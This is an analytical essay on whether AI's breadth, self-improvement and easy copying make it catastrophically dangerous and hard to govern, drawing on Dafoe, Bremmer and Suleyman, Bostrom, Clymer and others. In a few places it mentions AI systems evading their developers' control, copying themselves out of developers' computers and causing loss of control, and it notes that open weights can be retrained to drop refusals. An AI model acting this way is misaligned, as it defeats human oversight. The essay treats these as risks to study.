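# AI as a general-purpose technology with catastrophic risks: cross-domain reach, self-improvement and easy dissemination

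## General-purpose technologies, catastrophic risk and the three features

Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) policy argue that AI is harder to govern than earlier technologies because one system can work in many unrelated fields, AI may speed up its own development, and copies can reach very many people cheaply. They add that the combination makes a catastrophe more likely. Other writers think AI is like electricity or the internet, broad and disruptive but manageable with ordinary institutions.

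The dispute mixes three separate questions: whether AI has a given feature, whether that feature makes catastrophe more likely, and whether it makes AI harder to govern. A feature may make governing harder without adding danger. Cheap digital copying, for instance, made copyright difficult to enforce but did not endanger lives.

### The economists' idea

The phrase "general-purpose technology" comes from economists trying to explain long-run growth. Their standard models had treated technology as a single number. In a common version, output equals A × F(K, L), where K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is a multiplier for technology. Economists estimate A as whatever remains after accounting for capital and labour, so the estimate combines the effects of major inventions, such as the steam engine, with those of minor improvements, such as a slightly better pen.

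In 1995 Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg published a paper that began to break down the residual. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, summarize its criteria for a general-purpose technology: it spreads to most sectors, it keeps improving and so lowers its users' costs, and it makes new products and processes easier to invent. They also observe that most technologies meet each criterion to some degree, and that the last partly repeats the first, since invention is itself an activity to which the technology spreads. That overlap matters for AI because AI might help people invent better AI.

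In *Economic Transformations* (2005), Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar built a history of ten thousand years of Western growth around general-purpose technologies. They later reviewed the debate about these technologies in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, where they set out six characteristics and checked electricity against each.

| Characteristic | How electricity meets it |
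|---|---|
| It evolves together with the technologies that produce and support it | Cheap generation gave companies a reason to build transmission networks and more power stations |
| It enables many further inventions | Motors on individual machines let factories arrange the machines in the order of production, which helped to make Ford's assembly line possible |
| Some of those inventions change society and politics | The assembly line produced the family car, and the car helped to create the suburb |
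| It has no close substitute | Semaphore and fast mail could replace the telephone, but nothing could replace the power supply of a computer |
| It has a wide array of applications | A city-wide power failure stops most activity at once |
| It starts crude and improves | Some two centuries of work on electricity and magnetism preceded the telegraph, and decades more passed before electricity became a general source of power |

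Electrification was slow. Thomas Edison invented the incandescent bulb in 1879 and New York's Pearl Street power station was running by 1882, but Jovanovic and Rousseau date the electrification era from 1894, when electricity supplied about one per cent of the horsepower in the median manufacturing industry, to around 1929, when adoption levelled off. Many early adopters, including textile mills, just replaced the steam engine with an electric motor that turned the same shafts. Growth in output per hour fell as electrification began and recovered only after 1915, as centralised grids and machines with their own motors spread.

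Bekar and colleagues argue that the definition of a general-purpose technology should not require a slump of this kind, or any large effect on the whole economy. They give the laser as a counterexample. Observatories, shops and hospitals all use lasers, and many later inventions depend on them, but lasers fitted into the existing economy without much upheaval. A technology can therefore meet the definition and still have fairly undramatic effects, so showing that AI meets it would be little evidence about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

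The boundary of the category is also unclear. Reviewing the 2005 book *Economic Transformations*, Mokyr (2006) asked why its list includes ships but leaves out screws, which nearly every machine contains. Mokyr also objected that a printing press yields one kind of output with many uses, whereas electric power goes directly into making other goods. Bekar and colleagues respond with two definitions, one for technologies with many uses and a looser one for technologies in wide use, and they concede that some technologies will always fall just short. Here, a general-purpose technology is one that serves as an input across much of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Economic data are needed to determine whether AI already fits that description.

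### Three ways of seeing AI

Dafoe's *AI Governance*, the overview chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, uses a simpler definition, in which a general-purpose technology is a valuable input to many processes, economic or otherwise, and enables important complementary innovations. The definition doesn't require continued improvement, but Dafoe thinks such improvement makes some general-purpose technologies more transformative than others, and expects AI to keep improving a great deal.

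Seen as a general-purpose technology, AI should bring growth, which creates losers, resistance from people who expect to lose, and rivalry between states. It should also be dual-use, with both peaceful and harmful or military uses. Dafoe argues that arms control becomes especially difficult when the two kinds of use are hard to separate. But Dafoe explicitly says that none of this is new with AI, and recommends the history of earlier general-purpose technologies as a guide. To that extent, the chapter supports the writers who compare AI with electricity.

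Dafoe's second lens is AI as an information technology, one that improves how people produce, store, transmit or use information. Such technologies tend to cost a lot to create and very little to copy. The high initial costs favour a few large firms, but information is hard to protect. Just knowing that something is possible can help a competitor catch up, customers can often copy what they receive, and a disloyal employee can easily take files.

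The last lens is AI as an intelligence technology, an innovation in the ability to solve cognitive tasks. Dafoe's examples range from the abacus, a tool that does nothing without a user, through markets and bureaucracies, to corporations and military general staffs, which behave more like agents with their own goals. Agents create a problem of control. The managers of Enron, the American energy company, for example, used complex accounting to misrepresent its finances to people who were supposed to be able to check them. Dafoe suggests that an overseer of advanced AI might not only lack information but also not know which questions to ask.

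Dafoe presents the later categories as special cases of the earlier ones but calls the nesting imperfect. An abacus, for example, processes information and helps with a cognitive task, but it is not a general-purpose technology like electricity. Dafoe also offers the claims made under each lens as hypotheses for further study. The lenses help show where each part of the argument about AI comes from. Breadth comes from the general-purpose lens and easy copying from the information lens, while the idea that AI could do the work of AI researchers makes sense only if AI is a technology of intelligence.

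### What counts as a catastrophe

In debates about AI, a catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of civilisation or the permanent loss of human control. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a statute on the developers of the most advanced models, sets a much lower threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. This definition would exclude a collapse that built up over years through many separate decisions,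 because it would involve no single incident.

Harms also differ in how they come about. In misuse, a person uses the technology to do damage, as when a terrorist seeks help with a pathogen. In an accident, the system behaves in a way nobody intended. Loss of control is the extreme case, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it.

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that the categories of misuse and accident leave out many risks. They added structural risk, in which a technology changes the incentives around it until even careful people make dangerous choices. Their example is the railways of 1914. According to one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced European governments into rapid, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which helped to start the First World War even though the trains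 ran as intended. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but the example provides a usable test, which is whether the danger would have gone away if one person had acted differently. This is often true of misuse and accidents but usually not of structural harm.

Real accidents can have structural causes. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive car would compare badly with competitors' cars. At the time, the company's new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

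Structural harm tends to build slowly, though it can culminate abruptly, as in a war. It features prominently in the literature on extreme outcomes. Dafoe sorts these outcomes into four clusters, three of them mainly structural: inequality, turbulence and authoritarianism; war between great powers; and competition that gradually erodes what people value. The fourth, the control of AI systems, is the only one that centres on a machine doing what its makers did not want.

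### Making and running a model

All three features depend on how developers build AI models and let people use them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes this process in stages.

A model is a large mathematical function, arranged in layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on. During training, an algorithm compares the model's output on an example with the intended output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Whatever the model has learned about grammar or chemistry is stored in these weights, without anyone having programmed in the rules.

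The first stage, pre-training, runs this procedure over billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the resulting model. They may train it further on examples from one field, reward answers that people prefer, or, in mathematics and programming, reward answers that they can check for correctness. They also train it to refuse harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

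Much of that money buys compute, the computing power used to train models, run them and test new ideas. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. California's statute uses compute as a stand-in for capability and defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

Running a finished model also takes compute, though far less per use than training did. A user can often get better answers by letting the model use more compute for intermediate reasoning before it replies. Developers can also connect a model to a web browser, a memory and other software, which turns it into an agent that carries out multi-step tasks. A system's capabilities therefore depend on the hardware and software around the model as well as on its weights.

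The developer then decides who gets access. Some models stay inside the company. More often the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and lets customers send requests over the internet, so it can filter questions and answers, watch for abuse, correct faults and cut off users. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the weights for anyone to download. Most such releases are not fully open source, because the developer withholds the training data and the training code. Even so, the weights are enough to run the model privately, adapt it to a minority language or a medical speciality, or retrain it until it no longer refuses harmful requests. Hosting sites can take a model down, but nobody can recall the copies people have already made.

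A developer can also obtain much of a model's ability without its weights through distillation, which means training another model on the stronger model's outputs. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have produced highly capable models by fine-tuning existing ones on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Because distillation requires a stronger model, on its own it helps trailing developers catch up but does not advance the frontier.

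### The three features

Cross-domain reach is the ability of one AI system to do useful or harmful work in many unrelated fields. It comes from broad pre-training, because the same weights can help a lawyer draft a contract and help a programmer find a flaw in software, whether to fix it or exploit it. By contrast, a smallpox vaccine only protects against smallpox, and a missile only carries a warhead to a target. Even a highly original invention can be this narrow. Mokyr gives smallpox vaccination as an example of a radical invention with no obvious ancestors.

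Self-improvement means that AI systems contribute to the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. A model that writes training code for human engineers, or suggests which experiment to run next, counts even if it does not rewrite itself. Self-sustaining acceleration is a much stronger idea, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers or chips. Bekar and colleagues point out that engineers use computers to develop new chips, which then go into better computers. This makes computers a closer precedent for self-improvement than vaccines or missiles, which do no research or design work.

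Dissemination is the spread of an AI capability to more users and developers, whether by release, theft, imitation or falling cost. A model's weights can be copied without the materials and production line that each additional missile or vaccine dose requires. The copy takes up storage space, and running it still requires suitable chips. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to be only several months behind closed frontier models. A capability can also spread to millions of people through a service that its developer still controls and can switch off.

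## Why three features together are said to make AI dangerous and hard to govern

The case for treating AI as a special problem rests on the combination of these features. Its fullest statement is *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), an essay by Ian Bremmer, who founded the political consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, who ran the AI company Inflection AI at the time. Bremmer and Suleyman accept that older technologies have had some of these features, but argue that AI "is the first to combine them all".

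### Bremmer and Suleyman's argument

Bremmer and Suleyman compare AI with earlier technologies. Cars and aeroplanes improve in small steps, and their worst failures are individual accidents. Chemical and nuclear weapons can do far more damage, but they are difficult and expensive to develop and store, and harder still to share in secret. AI is useful enough that every country and company will want it, and software is easy to copy or steal. They therefore expect AI to spread in a way that those weapons have not.

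Bremmer and Suleyman's evidence dates from 2023. They point out that software that drives a car could also drive a tank, and that a system for diagnosing diseases might be able to create one. The compute used to train the most powerful models had grown about tenfold every year for a decade, and they thought developers would soon build systems that could improve themselves. To show how easily models spread, they cite Llama-1, a Meta language model that leaked onto the internet within days of its debut. Open-source teams had also matched OpenAI's GPT-3 after three years, with models less than a sixtieth of its size. Bremmer and Suleyman predicted that open versions of later models would arrive two or three years after the originals, but the gap has turned out to be several months.

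The paradox in the paper's title is that AI creates policy problems and also changes so fast that they become harder and harder to solve. According to the paper, any one of AI's features would challenge traditional models of governance, and together they make those models "hopelessly inadequate".

Besides these three features, the full list includes growing autonomy, damage with no obvious upper limit, and strong incentives for every government and company to build AI. Without the point about damage, the argument would show only that AI is awkward to regulate.

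Bremmer and Suleyman want rules that cover every country and every stage from chip production to end use, and they want AI companies to sign international agreements alongside governments. They also propose a "Geotechnology Stability Board", modelled on the body that coordinates financial regulators, with the authority to take dangerous models offline. In *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023), a shorter version for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, they warn that rules passed now may be irrelevant within months and write that AI may become the first technology able to improve itself, though computers are a partial precedent.

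### Earlier versions of the argument

Self-improvement is the oldest part of the argument. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently intelligent machine could increase its own intelligence, and that each gain would help it make the next, until it far surpassed people. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

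Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, had already used a similar idea in the book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He argued that AI does not belong on the same graph as progress in medicine, manufacturing and energy, because AI might start doing its own engineering, which even a very tall skyscraper will not do. He also expressed an early form of the worry about dissemination in his half-joking "Moore's Law for Mad Science". In the version quoted in *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?*, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months.

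Brundage and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, explained in more detail how breadth and easy copying could help attackers. They call an AI system efficient if it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and scalable if adding compute or copies lets it do the task many more times. One of their main examples is spear phishing, which means deceiving a victim with a message written for them. This works better than generic phishing, but it takes skilled research into each victim, so attackers have had to choose between tailoring their messages and reaching many people.

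An AI system that does the research would remove much of that trade-off. More people could attack, existing attackers could attack more often, and less valuable targets would become worth the effort. An attacker might not need to speak the victim's language. Brundage and colleagues say all this will happen "absent the development of adequate defenses". Self-improvement plays little part in their analysis.

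The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers technology in general and compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In this history, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers the method but cannot keep it secret for long. Persuading colleagues to stop publishing would mean telling them why, and scientists elsewhere would find the method on their own. People who wanted to destroy cities would then start doing so.

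*The Age of AI* (2021), by former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher, related the argument to military strategy. Gizmodo's *AI Could be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* quotes their warning that even the country that owns an AI weapon may not know exactly how powerful the weapon is. Deterrence and disarmament require each side to estimate what the other can and will do. On this account, AI could undermine arms control even if it never spread beyond a few states.

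### Mixed uses and divided responsibilities

Cross-domain reach makes AI harder to regulate because a tool's capabilities don't reveal what its owner will use it for. A government can restrict missile warheads without asking what their owners intend, but it can't tell from software that looks for security flaws whether the owner plans to fix the flaws or exploit them. Brundage and colleagues make a similar comparison between a drone that delivers packages and one that delivers explosives. They conclude that AI is dual-use in the same sense as human intelligence, so researchers probably cannot avoid harmful applications just by choosing harmless projects.

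Regulators therefore have to watch what people do with a system, which requires much more information than licensing an object does. They also need the right powers. Dafoe suggests asking whether an existing institution covers the right territory and subject, legitimately represents the people affected, and has enough competence and influence to change behaviour. Traffic safety agencies, which already regulate cars, meet these criteria fairly well for self-driving cars. They would still need new methods, such as testing the software in simulators, and plans for hackers taking over a whole fleet.

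No single regulator is obviously responsible for a general model. A medicines agency might examine its advice on drugs, and a financial regulator its use in trading, but neither would have much reason to ask whether the same model could help someone culture a pathogen. Bremmer and Suleyman accept that a single regime is insufficient for a general-purpose technology and call for different tools for different risks. This is hard to reconcile with their demand for rules without gaps, because dividing the work among more agencies creates more boundaries where a dangerous use can be missed.

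A technology with many uses can sometimes be regulated in parts. No single agency governs every use of electricity, so countries regulate wiring, appliances and power stations separately. The same approach could handle biased hiring software or an unsafe medical device that uses AI, because someone is already responsible for dealing with harm in those sectors. It works much less well when the harm is so large that a regulator acting at the point of use would be too late.

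### Rules that go out of date

Governments often fall behind new technologies, which scholars call the pacing problem. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, give several reasons. Developers know more than regulators do, technology companies can pay higher salaries than governments can, and interest groups lobby to protect whatever benefits them. Another reason is the Collingridge dilemma: a technology is easiest to shape before anyone knows its effects, and by the time they are clear, changing course is slow and expensive. Clarke and Whittlestone add that AI may speed up science in general. If it does, governments will also have to deal with other powerful technologies sooner, such as more accessible methods for engineering pathogens.

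Self-improvement would make the delay worse. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, call the problem "adaptation lag" and apply the term to both laws and developers' own safety work. Suppose an agency takes six months to design and run a new test. If AI progress becomes four times as fast, those six months bring as much change as two years did before, and worse dangers may already have replaced the ones the test was designed to detect.

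Some of this progress would also happen out of sight. When Clymer and colleagues wrote, government institutes in the United States and Britain tested models only before their public release, and had no way to track models that companies used internally for research. A company could therefore improve its models through several generations before an outside tester saw the result. Clymer and colleagues argue that society's ability to limit the damage depends on how long a dangerous capability takes to reach malicious or careless people after a company discloses it to its government. Secret or sudden progress would shorten that time.

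This mechanism requires only fast progress, so regulators could struggle even if that progress came from more chips and researchers rather than from AI automating its own development. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that existing safety practices were already failing to keep up, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Self-improvement could make this gap much wider.

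It also affects how rivals behave. According to Bremmer and Suleyman, China and the United States each fear the other gaining an advantage in AI more than anything the technology might do to society, so each would see a pause as "foolish unilateral disarmament". *The Age of AI*, which Kissinger wrote with two others, similarly predicts in a passage quoted by Gizmodo Australia that if the United States and its allies stopped, the world would become less balanced rather than more peaceful. If AI can help build better AI, being a few months behind looks even worse, because the leader may use that time to pull further ahead.

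Bostrom shows how this fear can lead careful people to take enormous risks. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations showed it would not. Suppose instead the calculations had left a one per cent chance of ending life on Earth, and ten more years of study would have settled the question. The Manhattan Project's leaders would presumably have wanted everyone to wait, but they might still have gone ahead for fear that Germany would build the bomb first.

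Even so, some people with very different expectations of AI support preventing unmonitored recursive self-improvement. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) records this agreement between proponents of a scenario in which AI rapidly automates its own development and proponents of the view that AI will spread slowly, like earlier technologies.

### Gaps in coverage and the lack of a recall

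Bremmer and Suleyman explain the problem of dissemination by contrasting AI with climate change. Climate change depends on total emissions, so every country that cuts its own helps a little. With AI, they argue, the worst-governed country or company determines how safe everyone is, because a single dangerous model could do untold damage anywhere. One defection can therefore undo the work of all the countries that comply.

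A government may be able to use hardware controls to stop a rival from buying the chips it needs to train a powerful model. But running a trained model takes far fewer chips, so these controls do little once a copy is outside its developer's control.

The way a company releases a model strongly affects whether a government can shut it down. In 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* reports that within hours the company had disabled the models for every customer, which it could do because it held the weights. A similar order could not have disabled copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. Bremmer and Suleyman's proposed board would face the same difficulty if it tried to take an open-weight model offline.

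A developer therefore has to get the decision right before publishing a model's weights. Once people run the model on their own computers, the developer no longer sees how they use it. IISD, a policy institute, notes in its summary of the 2026 assessment by Bengio and colleagues that misuse of open-weight models is particularly hard to prevent and trace. *Beyond the binary*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes several levels of openness and would allow a developer to open a model only when credible evidence shows that the risks can be managed.

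Secrecy has limits too. A government that discovers a dangerous use of AI faces the same predicament as Szilard in Bostrom's story. Announcing a ban would reveal that the use exists and works, but if the government stays silent, developers may publish the capability without realising that it is dangerous.

Still, regulating AI in some countries can help even if others leave it unregulated, although Bremmer and Suleyman write that there is little use in doing so. They would be right if any model, from any country, could cause a catastrophe as soon as it escaped. If only the few most capable models are that dangerous, rules in the countries where those models are developed would cover most of the risk for a while. Clymer and colleagues value slower spread because it gives people time to establish safety practices before more developers reach the frontier and coordination becomes harder. Many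 harms are also local, so a country that makes its own self-driving cars safer benefits whatever its neighbours do.

### What happens as the number of actors grows

The worry about spread can be expressed with simple arithmetic. Suppose n actors have access to a capability, and each has a probability p of causing a catastrophe with it in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The numbers below are only illustrative, because nobody has measured p.

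| Number of actors | Each actor's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe | Yearly chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% | about 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.1% | about 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 63% |
| 1,000, with defences that stop 99% of attempts | 0.001% | about 1% |

Even five actors would pose a combined risk of about 5 per cent over a decade. In a large population, the combined risk can be high even when each person's chance of causing a catastrophe is tiny. If a million people each have a one-in-a-million chance, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is about 63 per cent.

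Bostrom uses this reasoning in his thought experiment about nuclear bombs that are easy to make. One person probably could not destroy hundreds of cities, but among billions of people, hundreds would each destroy one. Some would act from hatred or for extortion, others because of delusions or just to see what would happen. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

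The calculation assumes that the actors are independent, but a thousand companies might run copies of the same model with the same hidden flaw. Brundage and colleagues point out that identical systems that receive the same inputs could all fail at once. In the extreme case, where all thousand can only fail together, the yearly chance of a failure would fall back to 0.1 per cent, but it would happen at every company. Human attackers may also influence one another. Bostrom expects that after one spectacular attack more people would think of trying it.

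The example also assumes that all actors have equal access and equal p, which is unrealistic. The total risk is roughly the sum of the individual risks, so adding 995 harmless hobbyists to five dangerous actors would not increase it. But AI could raise p as well as n. Brundage and colleagues argue that people may be more willing to attack if they can do so anonymously, from a distance and without seeing the victim.

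The most important omission from this arithmetic is defence. The people who protect computer networks and hospitals also get access to AI. As the last row of the table shows, if every tenfold increase in the number of actors came with a tenfold fall in each one's chance of success, the total would hardly change. Spread increases the danger only when access grows faster than defences improve, and the arithmetic does not show whether it will.

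### The missing premise

The three features together do not imply a catastrophe. Compilers, the programs that translate the code people write into machine instructions, have all three. Programmers in every field depend on them and use existing compilers to build better ones. Anyone can download a good compiler for free, and nobody could recall all the copies. Compilers have not endangered civilisation, because a compiler cannot do anything catastrophic on its own.

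A catastrophe also does not require the three features. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which each side could easily track the other's submarines and neither could detect a missile launch. The side that struck first would survive, or might at least expect to, so mutual fear could have started a nuclear war. This scenario requires two hostile states and one kind of weapon, which need not have broad uses, improve itself or spread easily.

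The argument about AI must therefore also assume that AI development will reach some potentially catastrophic capability before there are defences good enough to contain it. The three features then help explain why responding might be difficult. Breadth means such a capability might appear in more fields, self-improvement could bring it sooner, and dissemination could give more people access to it.

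How destructive a capability must be to meet the premise depends on how easy it is to use. Bostrom compares two projects that would each take five semi-skilled people a year. If the project produces a single small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, though terrorism would become much more dangerous. If it produces a pathogen that can kill billions after one release, only one group has to succeed, and Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably not last more than a few years. A capability that is fairly hard to use can therefore still meet the premise if one use is enough.

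Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is a general version of the premise. It holds that if technology keeps developing, civilisation will eventually gain capabilities that make its own devastation extremely likely, unless it leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group, no institution can reliably solve global problems of cooperation, and people have very diverse motives. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

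The hypothesis covers every possible technology, so it could be true even if AI were harmless. The argument about AI also doesn't need a claim this strong, because a moderate chance of catastrophe would be reason enough to worry. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but says it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The economist Robin Hanson was sceptical that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 reply to a draft, he wrote that many people in technology believe this is happening with guns, germs or computer hacking, but that none of them had produced a data series showing it. He also quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who thinks a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. The researcher Anders Sandberg looked for a trend in the damage small actors could do, using an index of the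 lethality of weapons, and found no strong one. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but lethality per dollar was about the same for nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

The flat historical trend is a good reason not to treat anything like Yudkowsky's "law" as an established pattern, but it is weaker evidence about what AI will do. If the trend stayed flat because small groups lacked the large teams of experts they needed, an AI system that supplies the expertise would weaken that limit, though the groups would still need materials and equipment. Tests of what inexperienced people can do with AI are more informative on this point than the history of weapons.

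Opinions also differ on whether defences would be enough. Barnett and Scher (2025) doubt that investing in defensive technology would suffice. They say that biological weapons, for example, look much easier to build than to defend against. Their paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to frontier AI development. Clymer and colleagues are unsure whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in different kinds of attack. They recommend caution once models can rapidly reach extreme capabilities, until someone has shown that society can withstand the attacks.

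The timing of attack and defence matters as much as their strength. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities as opening when people discover a dangerous method and closing when protection becomes affordable. AI might speed up both steps, but they happen at different speeds. An attacker needs only one working method, while a defender may have to find the weakness, fix it and then persuade millions of people and companies to install the fix. In biology, the last step could involve manufacturing and distributing a vaccine.

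A catastrophic capability harms no one until someone or something uses it, even if there is no defence against it. In a 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky warns against inferring what an AI system would do from what it could do. The reason a capability would be used depends on the kind of catastrophe. For misuse, it is enough that a few people have terrible motives. Loss of control requires an explanation of why an AI system would act against its makers' intentions, and a war between states requires an explanation of why leaders would see an advantage in fighting. None of these explanations follows from the three features.

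People who doubt the premise tend to favour different policies. A prominent example is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. According to oliviahelens's critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they recommend resilience as the main response to catastrophic risk. They also think that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal. Hanson similarly worried about reasoning from extreme cases, because for extreme scenarios that call for more government power, there are others that call for less.

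### Concentration and spread

Self-improvement and dissemination can also work against each other. A company that uses its best model to develop the next one may keep that model to itself and offer customers a weaker one. If each model speeds up work on the next, the company's lead grows and power becomes concentrated in one company or country. Competitors can reduce that lead and spread power more widely if they are able to steal the weights, imitate the model or train on its outputs.

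Bremmer and Suleyman think the few firms that dominate AI could either keep their advantage or be overtaken by many smaller developers. Clarke and Whittlestone also leave open whether AI will increase or reduce inequality in wealth and political power.

Both trends can occur at once, because the use of a technology can spread while control over it stays concentrated. Dafoe notes that a billionaire and someone on a median wage use largely the same navigation apps and social media, even though digital technology concentrates income. A company could likewise let hundreds of millions of people use a model and still decide alone what the model will do and who gets the next version first.

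The two trends bring different dangers. Barnett and Scher rate four possible futures for AI on each risk, based on their own judgement. They use "lock-in" to mean a harmful arrangement that becomes permanent, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government runs a national project and seeks global dominance | Low | High | High | High |
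| Private companies continue with light regulation | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Countries slow one another down by threatening sabotage | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries agree to halt dangerous development | Low | Low | Medium | Low |

In this table, moving from light regulation to a national project reduces the risk of misuse, because fewer people get access to the most dangerous systems, but increases the risk of war and of dictatorship. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that wider access can strengthen defences, spread AI's benefits and reduce the concentration of power.

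By the earlier rough arithmetic, limiting a capability to five actors instead of a thousand would backfire only if rivalry among the five raised each one's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe from 0.1 per cent to more than about 18 per cent. If the capability would otherwise spread to only a hundred actors, a rise to 2 per cent would be enough. So the case for concentration is strongest when the capability would otherwise spread very widely, and it depends on the few who keep it behaving reasonably well.

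Self-improvement could also make dissemination worse, depending on how much compute it takes. A stolen missile doesn't improve, but Clymer and colleagues point out that a stolen AI system could, without the thief having to recruit a team of researchers. An AI system that copied itself out of its developer's computers might also keep improving. However, Clymer and colleagues' definition of rapid improvement with "little compute" allows for up to 100 times what a frontier developer uses for training. If improvement needed close to that much, a stolen model would be of limited use to a small group, and the organisations with the largest data centres would stay ahead. But one theft could end the leader's advantage if improvement needed only a few rented machines.

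## Comparison with electricity, computers, nuclear weapons and biotechnology

Bremmer and Suleyman make the historical claim that AI is the first technology to combine these features. People who expect AI to be manageable usually compare it with electricity or computers, while people who fear a catastrophe tend to compare it with nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens. The entries below are rough judgements.

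| Technology | Range of uses | Contribution to its own improvement | Ease of copying | Worst plausible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Almost every industry and home | Small: electric tools help to make generators, but people design them | Low: someone must build each power station and line | Fires, electrocution, long blackouts |
| Computers and software | Almost every industry and home | Large: engineers use computers to design chips and write software | High for software, low for hardware | Failure of payment, power or hospital systems |
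| Nuclear weapons | War and deterrence | Very small: tests gave data for later designs | Very low: each bomb needs scarce material | A war that kills a large part of humanity |
| Biotechnology | Medicine, farming, some manufacturing | Moderate: enzymes and gene editing speed up biological research | Mixed: organisms reproduce, but altering them takes skill | A pandemic from an engineered pathogen |
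| AI | Most work done on a computer, some physical work | Large: models write code and help to plan experiments for new models | High for weights, though running them takes chips | Disputed, up to mass death or permanent loss of control |

Computers are the closest match to AI in the first three columns and differ from it mainly in the last. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, described how computers had grown from specialised machines with their own technical staff into a general tool that most companies used in research and design.

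Biotechnology resembles AI more than nuclear weapons do. A contagious pathogen copies itself without a factory, and nobody can recall it once it is released. Biologists also use the products of biotechnology in further research. But biotechnology has a narrower range of uses than AI, and working with a pathogen takes practical skill that is hard to learn from a text.

The last entry for AI partly repeats the others, because a pandemic planned with AI's help would also be a biotechnology disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about bioweapons is already online and controls on dangerous materials work against any attacker. Their argument is strong if AI adds little to what an attacker could find anyway, but weaker if AI supplies skills that most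 would-be attackers lack, because controls that can stop a few capable groups might not stop hundreds. Loss of control to AI systems, by contrast, has no counterpart in the other four rows.

### The comparison with the bomb

People who want strict controls on AI often take nuclear institutions as their model. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested an equivalent of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In *AI and the A-bomb*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) conclude that the differences between AI and nuclear technology matter more than the similarities.

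AI most resembles nuclear weapons in how it is produced. A bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, an advanced model requires large numbers of specialised chips, and few countries have enough of either. Klyman and Piliero estimate that the United States and China together account for more than two-thirds of the world's supply of the necessary compute. Both technologies also have peaceful and military uses and emerged during rivalries between great powers.

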